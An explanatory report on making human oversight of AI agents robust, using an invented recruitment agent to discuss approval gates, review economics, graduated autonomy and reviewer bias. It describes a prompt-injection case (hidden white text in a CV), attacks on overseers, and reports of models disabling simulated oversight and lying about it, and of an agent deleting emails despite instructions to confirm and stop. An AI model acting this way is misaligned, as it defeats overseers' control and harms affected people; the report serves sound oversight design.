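# Human Oversight of Autonomous AI Agents: Making It Robust Against Failure and Attack

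## What human oversight of an AI agent consists of

Human oversight of AI means that people supervise an AI system and can change what it does or undo its effects. Operators in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production long ago switched from running processes by hand to supervising the machines that run them, and researchers have studied for decades how well people do that job. The European Union's AI Act now requires human oversight for the AI systems it classes as high-risk.

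*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law for a working definition of oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. Because oversight must be deliberate, a colleague who happens to spot a mistake is not performing it. An organisation must first give someone the job, the training and a place in its structure.

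An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent with the goal of filling a job vacancy opens files, changes records and writes to people.

### How an agent works

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce more text. The model by itself only writes. Software around it carries out some of what it writes, and the work goes round in a cycle:

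1. The model reads the goal, its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. It produces a plan or a next step, often with a stated reason.
3. It writes a tool call, a request for a single action through another program, such as sending an email or deleting a record. The surrounding software executes the request.
4. The software adds the result to the text, and the model reads again.

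The cycle runs until the agent delivers something or fails. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes it as part of a longer sequence. A person specifies the task and its limits, the agent acts, and the person then inspects what happened and adjusts the instructions for next time.

In an invented example, a company receives 400 applications for a warehouse manager job. It gives an AI recruitment agent access to the applications inbox, the candidate database, outgoing email and the interview calendar, and the hiring manager asks the agent for a shortlist of ten. For each applicant, the agent opens the CV and certificates, looks for earlier applications, writes a note, sets the candidate's status and sends an invitation or a rejection. A recruiter in the personnel department is responsible for watching the agent's work and stepping in when needed.

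The recruiter is the overseer and the hiring manager is the user. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between a patient who talks to a mental-health chatbot and someone else who watches the conversation for danger. In practice, one person often has both roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents typically ask their own users for permission as they go, so users have to guard against harms while trying to get the work done. If the hiring manager approves his own shortlist, he is still acting as a user, and the company has no separate overseer.

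### Notice, judge, intervene

Whatever the arrangement, the overseer has to notice when something needs attention, judge whether it is wrong, and intervene while that still helps.

Suppose the agent cannot read a scanned forklift certificate, treats it as missing and rejects the applicant. The recruiter can correct this error only if she notices it, judges it correctly and intervenes. To notice it, she has to pick this rejection out of several hundred that look the same. To judge it, she has to open the scan and know that the certificate counts. To intervene, she has to restore the record and either hold back the rejection email or write to the applicant again.

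Intervening also does harm when the agent was right. Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of ambition for oversight. At the lowest, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the second, they detect its errors and decide whether to override it. At the highest, they correct wrong outputs and leave sound ones alone, and at best the person and system together do better than either would alone. A recruiter who overrules the agent at random does not meet this highest standard, even if some of her corrections happen to save good candidates from rejection.

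### Before, during and after the action

The oldest distinction is whether the agent must wait for a person's permission before it acts. With a human in the loop, it must, and the point where it pauses is called an approval gate. In the recruitment case, every rejection email sits in a queue until the recruiter releases it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can step in, so the emails go out while the recruiter follows a dashboard with a pause button.

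People also oversee systems without being present. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, list three forms of oversight on the loop: watching live, checking afterwards, and setting constraints and limits of authority before the system runs. The recruiter might read a sample of rejections each Friday. She might also decide in advance that the agent may never reject anyone whose documents it failed to open. Review afterwards scales most easily with the volume of work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study in which tutors reviewed logs of students' conversations with an AI system, predicts that it will become more common for that reason. Its weakness is that errors take effect before anyone reviews them, so an applicant rejected on Monday already has the rejection when the recruiter checks on Friday.

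In practice, overseers combine these methods. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, found that developers set limits on agents beforehand, draft plans with them, watch them run and review the results. Developers are a favourable case for oversight because they mostly supervise work that they could do themselves and can often test.

The phrase "human in the loop" is therefore not very informative unless you know where in the loop the human is. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, notes that each position comes with different information and a different workload, and that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in a single action. The recruiter may be right to approve "reject applicants without a forklift certificate", but she could not learn from that plan that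 the agent cannot read scans.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

A person can hold any of these positions without reducing risk. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions: an action exists that would avert the harm, she knows about the harm and the action, she is able to carry the action out, and she wants to. They derive these conditions from the purpose of oversight, because no one can reliably avert a harm without meeting all four.

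Knowledge, which they call epistemic access, means that the recruiter knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions she has and what each would cause. She may need social or legal knowledge rather than technical knowledge, for instance that a two-year gap in a CV may be parental leave. If her screen reads "rejected: requirements not met" and leaves out the unreadable scan, she will confirm a wrong decision in good faith.

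Causal power means the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much she needs depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that a person can disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. They warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to work, such as pressing a broken stop button or objecting in a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default. The recruiter has a pseudo-option if she can change an applicant's status from "rejected" back to "under review" but the agent resets it on its next run.

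Self-control means that the recruiter can choose any of the courses open to her and follow through. Exhaustion can take it away, as can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Ditz and colleagues add threats, because a person who acts under threat carries out someone else's decisions. More ordinarily, the recruiter may have stopped reading by her three-hundredth approval on a Friday afternoon, even though the information is on her screen and the button works.

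Fitting intentions means that the overseer intends to reduce risks while giving due weight to the other interests at stake. In an extreme failure, a racist overseer of an admissions system overwrites high rankings for applicants of colour. A conflict of roles is more common. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who must prevent unfairness in hiring but who, as personnel manager, must also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict when the only remedy for an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly also has a reason not to look closely for unfairness.

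Strength in one condition does not make up for the absence of another. Without a working override, even an alert, honest, well-informed recruiter can only watch what the agent does. A recruiter who can override any decision still has to guess which ones to override if they don't know what the agent did.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that meeting the first three conditions is what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome. If a company appoints an overseer but gives her neither information nor power, it gains no protection, and on this account she is not morally responsible for the outcome, although the company can still blame her. Gaube and colleagues describe the same danger as an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it.

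Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because overseeing a tool for ranking applicants requires different things from overseeing a factory robot. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. This is reasonable, but it leaves most of the difficulty in deciding what counts as sufficient. The conditions are useful for explaining why a given arrangement failed, but not for predicting how many of the agent's errors the company's recruiter will catch, which the company would have to measure.

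### Why agents are harder to oversee

An older recruitment tool would have scored each applicant, and nothing would have happened until the recruiter had looked at the score and the CV and made a decision. Agents remove most of the conditions that made this oversight manageable.

If the agent makes six tool calls for each of 400 applicants, the recruiter has 2,400 calls to approve. At thirty seconds each, that would take her twenty hours, and she could just as well read the applications herself. Baum and colleagues see a dilemma here. If a person reviews every small action, the agent loses the autonomy that was the reason for using it. If she reviews only overall patterns, she learns of some harms after they have happened, because the stakes of each step can be low while the consequences add up. For example, each rejection of an applicant with a foreign certificate might look defensible,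 and the recruiter could see that the agent was rejecting nearly all such applicants only after a few dozen cases.

An agent's speed makes oversight harder. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who face long streams of intermediate steps, produced faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Some of those steps also cannot be undone. A recruiter can correct a database entry, but she cannot unsend an email, and she loses a candidate who accepts another job after being rejected by mistake.

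Many systems also divide the work among several agents. One agent might screen job applicants and pass summaries to another that schedules interviews. If the first misreads a CV, the second may act on the mistake without opening the CV itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts, warns that errors can spread between agents and that agents built on the same underlying model may fail together. It adds that evidence of such failures in deployed systems is still limited.

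The company can test only part of this beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers build agents to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions or every failure in advance. Testing behaviour over many steps also takes far more resources than testing single answers. They conclude that people have to assess an agent's actions while it runs.

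Researchers disagree here. Baum and colleagues think agents undermine monitoring during the run more than any other oversight function, and they would put more of the effort into inspection afterwards and rules set beforehand, including conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Both papers present arguments rather than an experiment comparing the two approaches. Mitchell and colleagues have the stronger case on harms that nobody foresaw, since a rule written in advance will probably not cover them, but Baum and colleagues' case is stronger on workload. The two approaches can also work together, because when a rule stops the agent at an unreadable document, the recruiter learns where to look during the run.

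### What people in the loop cannot do

Bengio and colleagues accept that it is important to design AI systems to work with people where wrong decisions can do significant harm, as in finance, healthcare or policing. But they say that having a human in the loop is "often impractical". Sometimes decisions come too quickly, as in a chat application with millions of users. In other cases human bias and error increase the risk. People also tend towards automation bias, accepting a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

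The objection about speed is weaker for recruitment than for chat. A rejection email can wait a day without harming anyone, so the company could have a person review that action first even if it could not do so for all 2,400 actions. The other two objections apply in full, because delaying the email does not make the recruiter's judgment better than the agent's.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has contributors from governments, universities and AI companies, states that people cannot approve each action as agents carry out longer chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, which deployers should choose according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. It also recommends live monitoring, review in batches and help from other AI systems.

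### Failure and attack

The unreadable certificate was an unintended failure, whereas an attack is deliberate. For example, an applicant might put a line of white text on the white background of his CV, telling the agent to rank him first. The recruiter wouldn't see the line, but the agent would read it. This is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an agent reads to change what the agent does. Bengio and colleagues consider it particularly difficult to defend against because the instructions arrive in content that neither the user nor the developer controls.

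The distinction between failure and attack changes what counts as adequate oversight. If the recruiter checks a random tenth of the agent's decisions, she gets a fair estimate of how often it fails and will soon find any common fault. The same check may be nearly worthless against an attack, because an applicant needs to succeed only once and there is a nine in ten chance that his file is not in the sample. An attacker who learns which decisions she checks can also target the others.

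Ditz and colleagues, some of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue that human oversight gives attackers a new target, and they identify threats to each of the four conditions. An attacker could falsify what the recruiter sees, disable her controls, threaten her, or get an accomplice hired in her place.

Some cases don't fit well as either failures or attacks. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory tests in which AI models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. This is a failure by definition, because no outsider had attacked and no developer had wanted that result, but it would look much more like an attack to an overseer who relies on the agent's own account of its work.

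## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

The recruiter cannot review all 2,400 of the agent's tool calls, so somebody has to decide which ones she sees. Companies usually set rules for this once, and software then applies them to each action.

### How an approval gate works

An approval gate sits between the agent and its tools, and a typical one works like this:

1. The agent writes a tool call, such as a rejection email to one applicant. The software holds the call back instead of executing it.
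2. A rule assigns the action to a class. The usual criteria are how much harm the action could do, whether anyone could undo it, and how far its effects reach. Changing an internal note has a short reach, while an email affects someone outside the company.
3. Depending on the class, the software runs the action, refuses it or puts it in a queue for a person.
4. If the action has to wait, the agent stops. The person approves or rejects the action, or in some systems edits it, and the agent carries on from there.

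*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes gates that check each action against a list of forbidden actions first, then a list of permitted ones, and send it to a person if it is on neither. An action that nobody thought of when writing the lists therefore goes to a person instead of running.

The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends refusing the action by default if the approver is unreachable or if the agent tries something new that no approval policy covers.

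Step 2, classifying the actions, is difficult, and some systems ask a language model to do it. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that browses the web and handles files, and includes the instructions for such a model. Under these instructions, the model must require approval for anything irreversible or potentially harmful, such as submitting a form or making a purchase. A harmless search query can go ahead without approval. When in doubt, the model should ask.

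Models make mistakes when they classify tools. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared a model's labels for what 120 tools can do with labels from three people. If a user had banned a whole category of action, the model's labels would have let through 14% of the tools in that category and blocked 4% of the tools outside it. Sending the model's least confident labels to a person cut the 14% to 11%, but its confident mistakes still got through. The model also labelled each tool as a whole, not each use of it. In the recruitment case, "update candidate record" would get the same label whether the agent corrects a phone number or changes "shortlisted" to "rejected".

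### Actions, plans and batches

Approving each action lets the recruiter decide whether every email is sent, but she spends the day answering requests, often with little information to judge them by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval designs in use and finds that most prompts in working products show a raw command on one line. The more informative displays are for file edits and plans.

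Approving a plan takes fewer decisions than approving each action, and it can catch errors that are hard to see one action at a time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that an agent can respect every permission and still exceed its task. Suppose the recruitment agent starts looking up applicants on social media. Each search is a read action that looks harmless, and the recruiter would object only if they saw "check applicants' social media" in the plan. But a plan does not reveal errors in single actions, as with the unreadable scans, and the agent may later depart from it.

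With batch approval, the agent prepares all 390 rejections as drafts, and the recruiter reviews them before any go out. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends generally preferring reversible forms of action, such as drafts, dry runs and recycle bins. A batch also lets her spot a pattern, such as the rejection of nearly everyone with a foreign certificate, while she can still stop it. However, batching delays the rejections, and if one button releases all 390, she may be tempted to press it without reading them.

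These methods suit different actions. The company could have the recruiter approve the screening criteria as a plan, approve rejections in a daily batch, and individually approve only rare and serious steps like withdrawing a job offer.

### Limits fixed in advance

Some actions need no approval because the agent cannot take them. The company can give the agent read-only access to salary records, or not connect it to the tool that deletes candidate records.

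IMDA prefers building limits of this kind into the software to putting instructions in the agent's prompt, which the agent may not follow. Yan recounts how an agent that a safety researcher had told to "confirm before acting" began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. IMDA also describes a stricter arrangement, which Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may pay out in total. Secure hardware then blocks anything beyond those limits, so the director makes one decision a month instead of one per payment.

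A limit has to cover every way of producing an effect, not just one. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. If the recruitment agent has no email tool but can write calendar invitations, it could put the rejection in an invitation.

Limits also require people to commit in advance, and some evidence suggests that they would rather not. In an experiment by Yan, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or denied every action. A second decided only on actions that a model escalated. A third began by setting a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

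The group with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the group that decided everything case by case. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the group with rules, a person approved 133 when prompted. Careless "allow" rules were therefore not the main reason for the difference, and participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably reduce the total time spent.

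This was a small simulation with nothing at stake, and Yan added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment, so the exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. But it is clear enough that an "ask" rule only postpones the decision to a moment when the person may be busier.

### When is it worth asking?

A common rule, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes as a formula, is that an agent should ask a person for approval if the estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the action costs more than a set budget. This rule is easy to program, but it requires a recruiter to approve every email the agent sends, however trivial, because sending an email is irreversible.

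A better rule compares what a review is likely to save with what it costs. Ask a person when

p × L × d > c

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it is, d is the chance that the overseer catches it, and c is the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the company still bears the share of that loss that the overseer misses, and pays c on top. The difference between the two is p × L × d − c.

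Suppose 0.5% of the agent's rejections are wrongful, each wrongful rejection costs €10,000, the recruiter catches 60% of them, and a review costs €2 of her time. The expected saving per review is 0.005 × €10,000 × 0.6 = €30, fifteen times the cost, so she should review the rejections. If only 0.01% are wrongful, the expected saving falls to €0.60 and the review isn't worth €2. Reviewing breaks even when one rejection in 3,000 is wrongful.

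*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives much the same rule. In its simplest version, a person should review every action if the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and should review none otherwise. This is the formula above with d equal to 1, meaning the reviewer is perfect.

The result depends heavily on whose losses L includes. Wrongly rejected applicants lose a job, and most will never find out why or complain. A company that counts only its own legal costs will set L far too low and conclude that hardly anything needs review.

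### Where the rule breaks down

The biggest problem is that nobody knows p very well. With a break-even point of one in 3,000, the company would have to distinguish between error rates that both look like "almost never". For attacks, p isn't even a stable frequency, since it depends on how many applicants decide to hide instructions in their CVs. Reversibility helps because it limits L, whatever p is. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes criteria for how far to automate an action, treats reversibility as the most important one for a similar reason, which is that an error does less harm if it can be undone.

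Harm can also build up over steps that each look harmless. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) calculates the chance that a chain of dependent steps succeeds by multiplying the chances of success for each step. If each of the six tool calls for an applicant goes right 99.5% of the time, and the errors are independent, all six go right only about 97% of the time, so around twelve of the 400 applicants would have an error in their file. The company should therefore estimate p for the whole decision about an applicant, not for a single call.

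The rule still works when small harms merely add up, because the cost of reviewing them adds up too. It can fail when one action makes another more harmful. For instance, fifty rejections of applicants with foreign certificates may amount to discrimination, a harm that can't be attributed to any single email. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models the case where errors spread through unreviewed actions. If *a* is the share of actions without review and *h* is the basic harm per unreviewed action, the harm per unreviewed action grows to *h* × (1 + β*a*), where β measures how strongly errors spread. If *c* is the cost of reviewing one action, total cost is lowest when the unreviewed share is (*c* − *h*) / (2β*h*), as long as this lies between 0 and 1. In a worked example where *h* is a third of *c*, that share is 78%, so a person reviews about a fifth of the actions, whereas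 the simple rule would have her review none.

Finally, d plausibly falls as requests multiply, though the size of the drop needs to be measured. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched approval off to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. These reports don't show how common this is among all users.

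Because d can fall as requests increase, the company can't apply the rule to one action at a time. Suppose the recruiter gets 20 risky requests a day, each with a 0.5% chance of a €10,000 loss, and could also get 180 milder ones, each with a 0.05% chance of the same loss. At d = 0.6, reviewing a mild request saves an average of €3 and costs €2, so it passes the test. But if the extra requests tire her so much that d drops to 0.4, the mild ones only break even, and the net saving on the risky ones falls from €560 to €360 a day. The company would then do better to send only the 20 risky requests, even though each mild one passed the test on its own.

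The formula also covers only harms from actions that go through the approval gate. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 documented incidents with deployed agents and finds some failures that an approval checkpoint would have missed. These likely include omissions. If the recruitment agent never opens an application, there is no action for anyone to approve.

### More requests than one person can review

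Suppose the rule selects 200 consequential actions a day and each takes three minutes to review properly. Reviewing them all would take ten hours, but one overseer working eight hours without a break could review only 160.

At this point a review costs more than the €2 in wages, because it takes three minutes that could go to another request. The company should therefore rank requests by expected saving per minute and have the recruiter review them in that order until her time runs out. It must also decide what to do with the 40 left over each day. If they wait, the backlog reaches 200 after five days. The company could hire a second reviewer, take those actions away from the agent, or let them run and check them afterwards. If it doesn't decide, the recruiter will probably spend less than three minutes on each request to get through them all, and no one will notice that d has changed.

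Some decisions, though rarely those about hiring, must be made before a competent person could review them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* observes that approving each action is then impossible, so the choice is between letting the agent act alone and not automating the action at all.

IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, which sells business automation software, decides which of its agent's actions need approval. The agent works on internal IT requests, and Dayos scored every type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, run without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it before anything happens. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes. If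 the recruitment company could sort its 200 actions in the same proportions, 60 would need approval, which would take three hours.

Sorting actions by reversibility depends on judging correctly which ones can be undone. Dayos classifies requests for access as fully reversible. An engineer can withdraw access, but the person who had it will still know what they read in the files they opened.

### What Singapore recommends

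Under the May 2026 version of IMDA's framework, companies should define checkpoints that require human approval. The framework suggests four triggers. High-stakes actions and irreversible actions are the familiar ones. The third is unusual behaviour, such as an agent choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and the fourth covers boundaries that users set for themselves, such as a spending limit. The third trigger is useful in recruitment because it could stop an agent that suddenly rejects twice as many applicants as usual, even though each rejection looks routine.

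The framework also describes how X0PA, which sells AI recruitment software, keeps human approval at shortlisting and final selection. The company shows recruiters the reasons for the agent's rankings and trains them to expect certain mistakes, such as misreading unusual career paths. The account gives no figures on how many errors the recruiters catch.

IMDA advises companies to check whether approval still works by tracking how long reviewers take and how often they reject or change an action. A low rate of rejections and changes may mean that reviewers are approving everything without reading it, but it may also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. If 0.5% of actions are wrong, even a perfect reviewer would reject nothing in more than a third of 200-request batches.

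### Relaxing approval as the agent gains a record

The 2026 Singapore Consensus supports both human decisions at defined points and graduated autonomy, in which an agent starts under tight approval requirements and the people responsible relax them as it demonstrates reliability. Developers should use performance data to decide when to relax the requirements, instead of fixing the level of autonomy permanently. The principle does not specify how much reliability is enough.

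The natural objection is that a good record on routine work is weak evidence about rare cases. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) supports this objection by calculating what a run of successes can prove. An agent with a true failure rate of ε has a (1 − ε)^N chance of completing N independent actions without a failure. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record does not rule out with 95% confidence. After ten approved actions without a failure, that rate is 25.9%. Getting it below 0.5% takes about 600 such actions, and getting it below the break-even point of one in 3,000 takes about 9,000, or more than 22 vacancies with 400 applicants each.

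An agent's track record provides much weaker evidence about rare cases. Suppose the agent correctly handles all 400 applicants for one vacancy, four of whom have a scanned foreign certificate. The overall record rules out a failure rate above about 0.75%, but the four successes with scanned foreign certificates are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% for such applicants.

Some of the 400 successes may have been errors, because the record consists of a person's approvals and would count any error the recruiter approved without reading as a success. For this reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as a wish to let the system decide in future. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that real review and rubber-stamping look identical in a log that contains only acceptances and rejections. Reliability can also decline unnoticed as conditions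 move away from those of the original tests, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends testing agents again at regular intervals. A change of the underlying model is an even better reason to restart the count.

So the objection succeeds against relaxing approval for an agent as a whole, but it is weaker when approval is relaxed only for one narrow kind of action that is common and easy to undo, where successes accumulate quickly and a mistake does little harm. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a scheme of this type, in which an agent gains autonomy separately for each skill, after few of its outputs have needed correction over a set period and a person has explicitly authorised the promotion. The agent loses that autonomy automatically if corrections become more frequent or the inputs become too unfamiliar. The scheme works only if someone keeps checking a sample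 of the agent's outputs, because unreviewed outputs produce no corrections.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* adds that the most severe classes of action should always need a person's approval, however good the agent's record. The recruitment agent could, for example, schedule interviews alone after a few good months, but the recruiter would still have to approve any rejection based on a document the agent could not open. Rejections and shortlistings also depend on text that applicants write, and a clean record does not show that the agent would withstand an attacker who has not applied yet.

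## Why overseers approve harmful actions

Once an action reaches the recruiter, the value of the approval gate depends on *d*, the chance that she catches a harmful one. The 60% used in the calculations above was only an assumption. In some experiments people did far worse, although they were competent and had the evidence in front of them.

A harmful action can get past an overseer in two ways. For example, a recruiter reviewing an agent's rejection of a job applicant may see nothing wrong with it, or she may doubt it and approve it anyway because she is behind schedule or expects the agent to be right. The applicant gets the same email either way, but the company would have to change what the recruiter can see in the first case and her reasons for approving rejections she doubts in the second.

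### Signal detection theory

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying signal detection theory, which psychologists already use, to people who oversee AI. The paper distinguishes an overseer's sensitivity, meaning how well she can detect errors, from her response bias, meaning how readily she reports an error for a given amount of evidence.

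Each rejection looks more or less suspicious to the recruiter. Wrongful rejections tend to look more suspicious than sound ones, but a sound rejection of an unusual CV can look worse than a wrongful one with a tidy note. She has to choose how suspicious a rejection must look before she stops the email. If she lowers that threshold, she stops more wrongful rejections but also more sound ones.

Two proportions describe how she does. The hit rate H is the share of harmful actions that she stops, which is the same thing as *d*. The false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless actions that she stops. From these the theory calculates sensitivity, written d′, and the criterion *c*:

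d′ = z(H) − z(F)

*c* = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the recruiter cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones at all. A positive *c* means she leans towards approving, and a negative *c* means she leans towards objecting. The formulas make the simplifying assumption that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of action.

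Suppose the recruiter stops 80% of wrongful rejections and 10% of sound ones. Then z(H) is 0.84 and z(F) is −1.28, so d′ is about 2.12 and *c* is 0.22. After the hiring manager complains about delays, the recruiter starts stopping emails only when she is fairly sure. Her false-alarm rate falls to 1%, where z(F) is −2.33. She can still tell wrongful rejections from sound ones as well as before, so d′ remains 2.12 and z(H) must be −0.20, which gives a hit rate of about 42%.

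In a batch of 1,000 rejections, five of them wrongful, she used to stop four of the wrongful ones and delay about 100 sound ones. Now she stops two and delays ten. The hiring manager notices the 90 fewer delays, but probably nobody notices that two more people wrongly lost a chance at the job.

In Yan's experiment with the simulated assistant, participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. The same calculation gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a *c* of about 0.66, meaning they could tell the two kinds apart fairly well but leaned towards approving. They spent an average of only about eight seconds on each action.

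However, Yan's hit rate partly measures personal preference. Of the 34 participants whom Yan asked about every action, 30 approved an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven approved a public post saying the user was travelling. Some who approved the call may simply have thought it was a good idea.

Langer and colleagues point out a related difficulty: whether a rejection was unfair depends on which standard of fairness the company adopts. Misreading a certificate, by contrast, is a factual error. A recruiter who compares rejection rates between groups may flag different decisions from one who compares equally qualified individuals, so the company has to choose a standard before it can measure her hit rate.

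### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias can lead people to give wrong answers when they would have been right on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds the clearest experimental estimate in a study by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

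When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly dropped from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. The AI was simulated, and its error rate of 12 in 40 was high, so the exact figures may not apply in a working hospital.

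Some of this deference may not be specific to machines. People also defer to other people, and they anchor on almost any number they are shown, starting from it and adjusting too little. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separated these general tendencies from deference specific to AI by changing only the stated source of a proposed grade. The study gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with each of its five answers already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others.

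Teachers saw a proposed grade of 5 for work that deserved an 8, and they could work out the right grade from the marks on the page. Those who thought a colleague had proposed the 5 still gave grades that were off by 1.39 points on average. This looks like anchoring on the proposed grade, but every group saw a proposal, so there is no way to tell how much of the error it caused. Teachers who thought an AI had proposed the 5 were off by 1.59 points. After statistical adjustment, the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

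That asymmetry is a problem for recruitment, where a wrongful rejection is equivalent to a harsh mark. The cause of the asymmetry is less certain. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to teachers who considered the AI competent and responsible, yet on average the teachers rated the AI well below the human colleague on those qualities.

*BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose between job candidates with the help of a racially biased AI. They picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, whereas people without its help chose equally across racial groups. If the recruitment agent ranks some group too low, the recruiter may well confirm the ranking and believe she has used her own judgement.

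### Rare faults

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and they would be far rarer for the recruiter than in either experiment above. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and every teacher saw a wrong grade, while the recruiter's agent gets perhaps one rejection in 200 wrong.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

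The effect also appears among experts at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in one session, so half of the images they saw showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily work than in that session. The images were identical, so the difference cannot come from some cancers being harder to see. The frequency of cancer in screening is also close to the frequency in the recruiter's situation, since about three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

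One explanation is that people learn to stop looking sooner when nearly every search finds nothing. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that in more than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss, they never looked at the right area. After 200 sound rejections in a row, the recruiter may likewise read only the agent's note and stop opening the scanned CV.

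Signal detection theory adds another explanation, which does not require any carelessness. The criterion that minimises the total cost of mistakes is

*c* = ln(β) / d′, where β = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and *p* is again the chance that an action is harmful. If the recruiter simply tries to be right as often as possible, she treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly. With *p* at 0.5%, β is 199 and her best *c* is about 2.5. At a d′ of 2.12 she would then stop only about 8% of wrongful rejections. Almost all of her decisions would be correct, because almost all of the agent's are.

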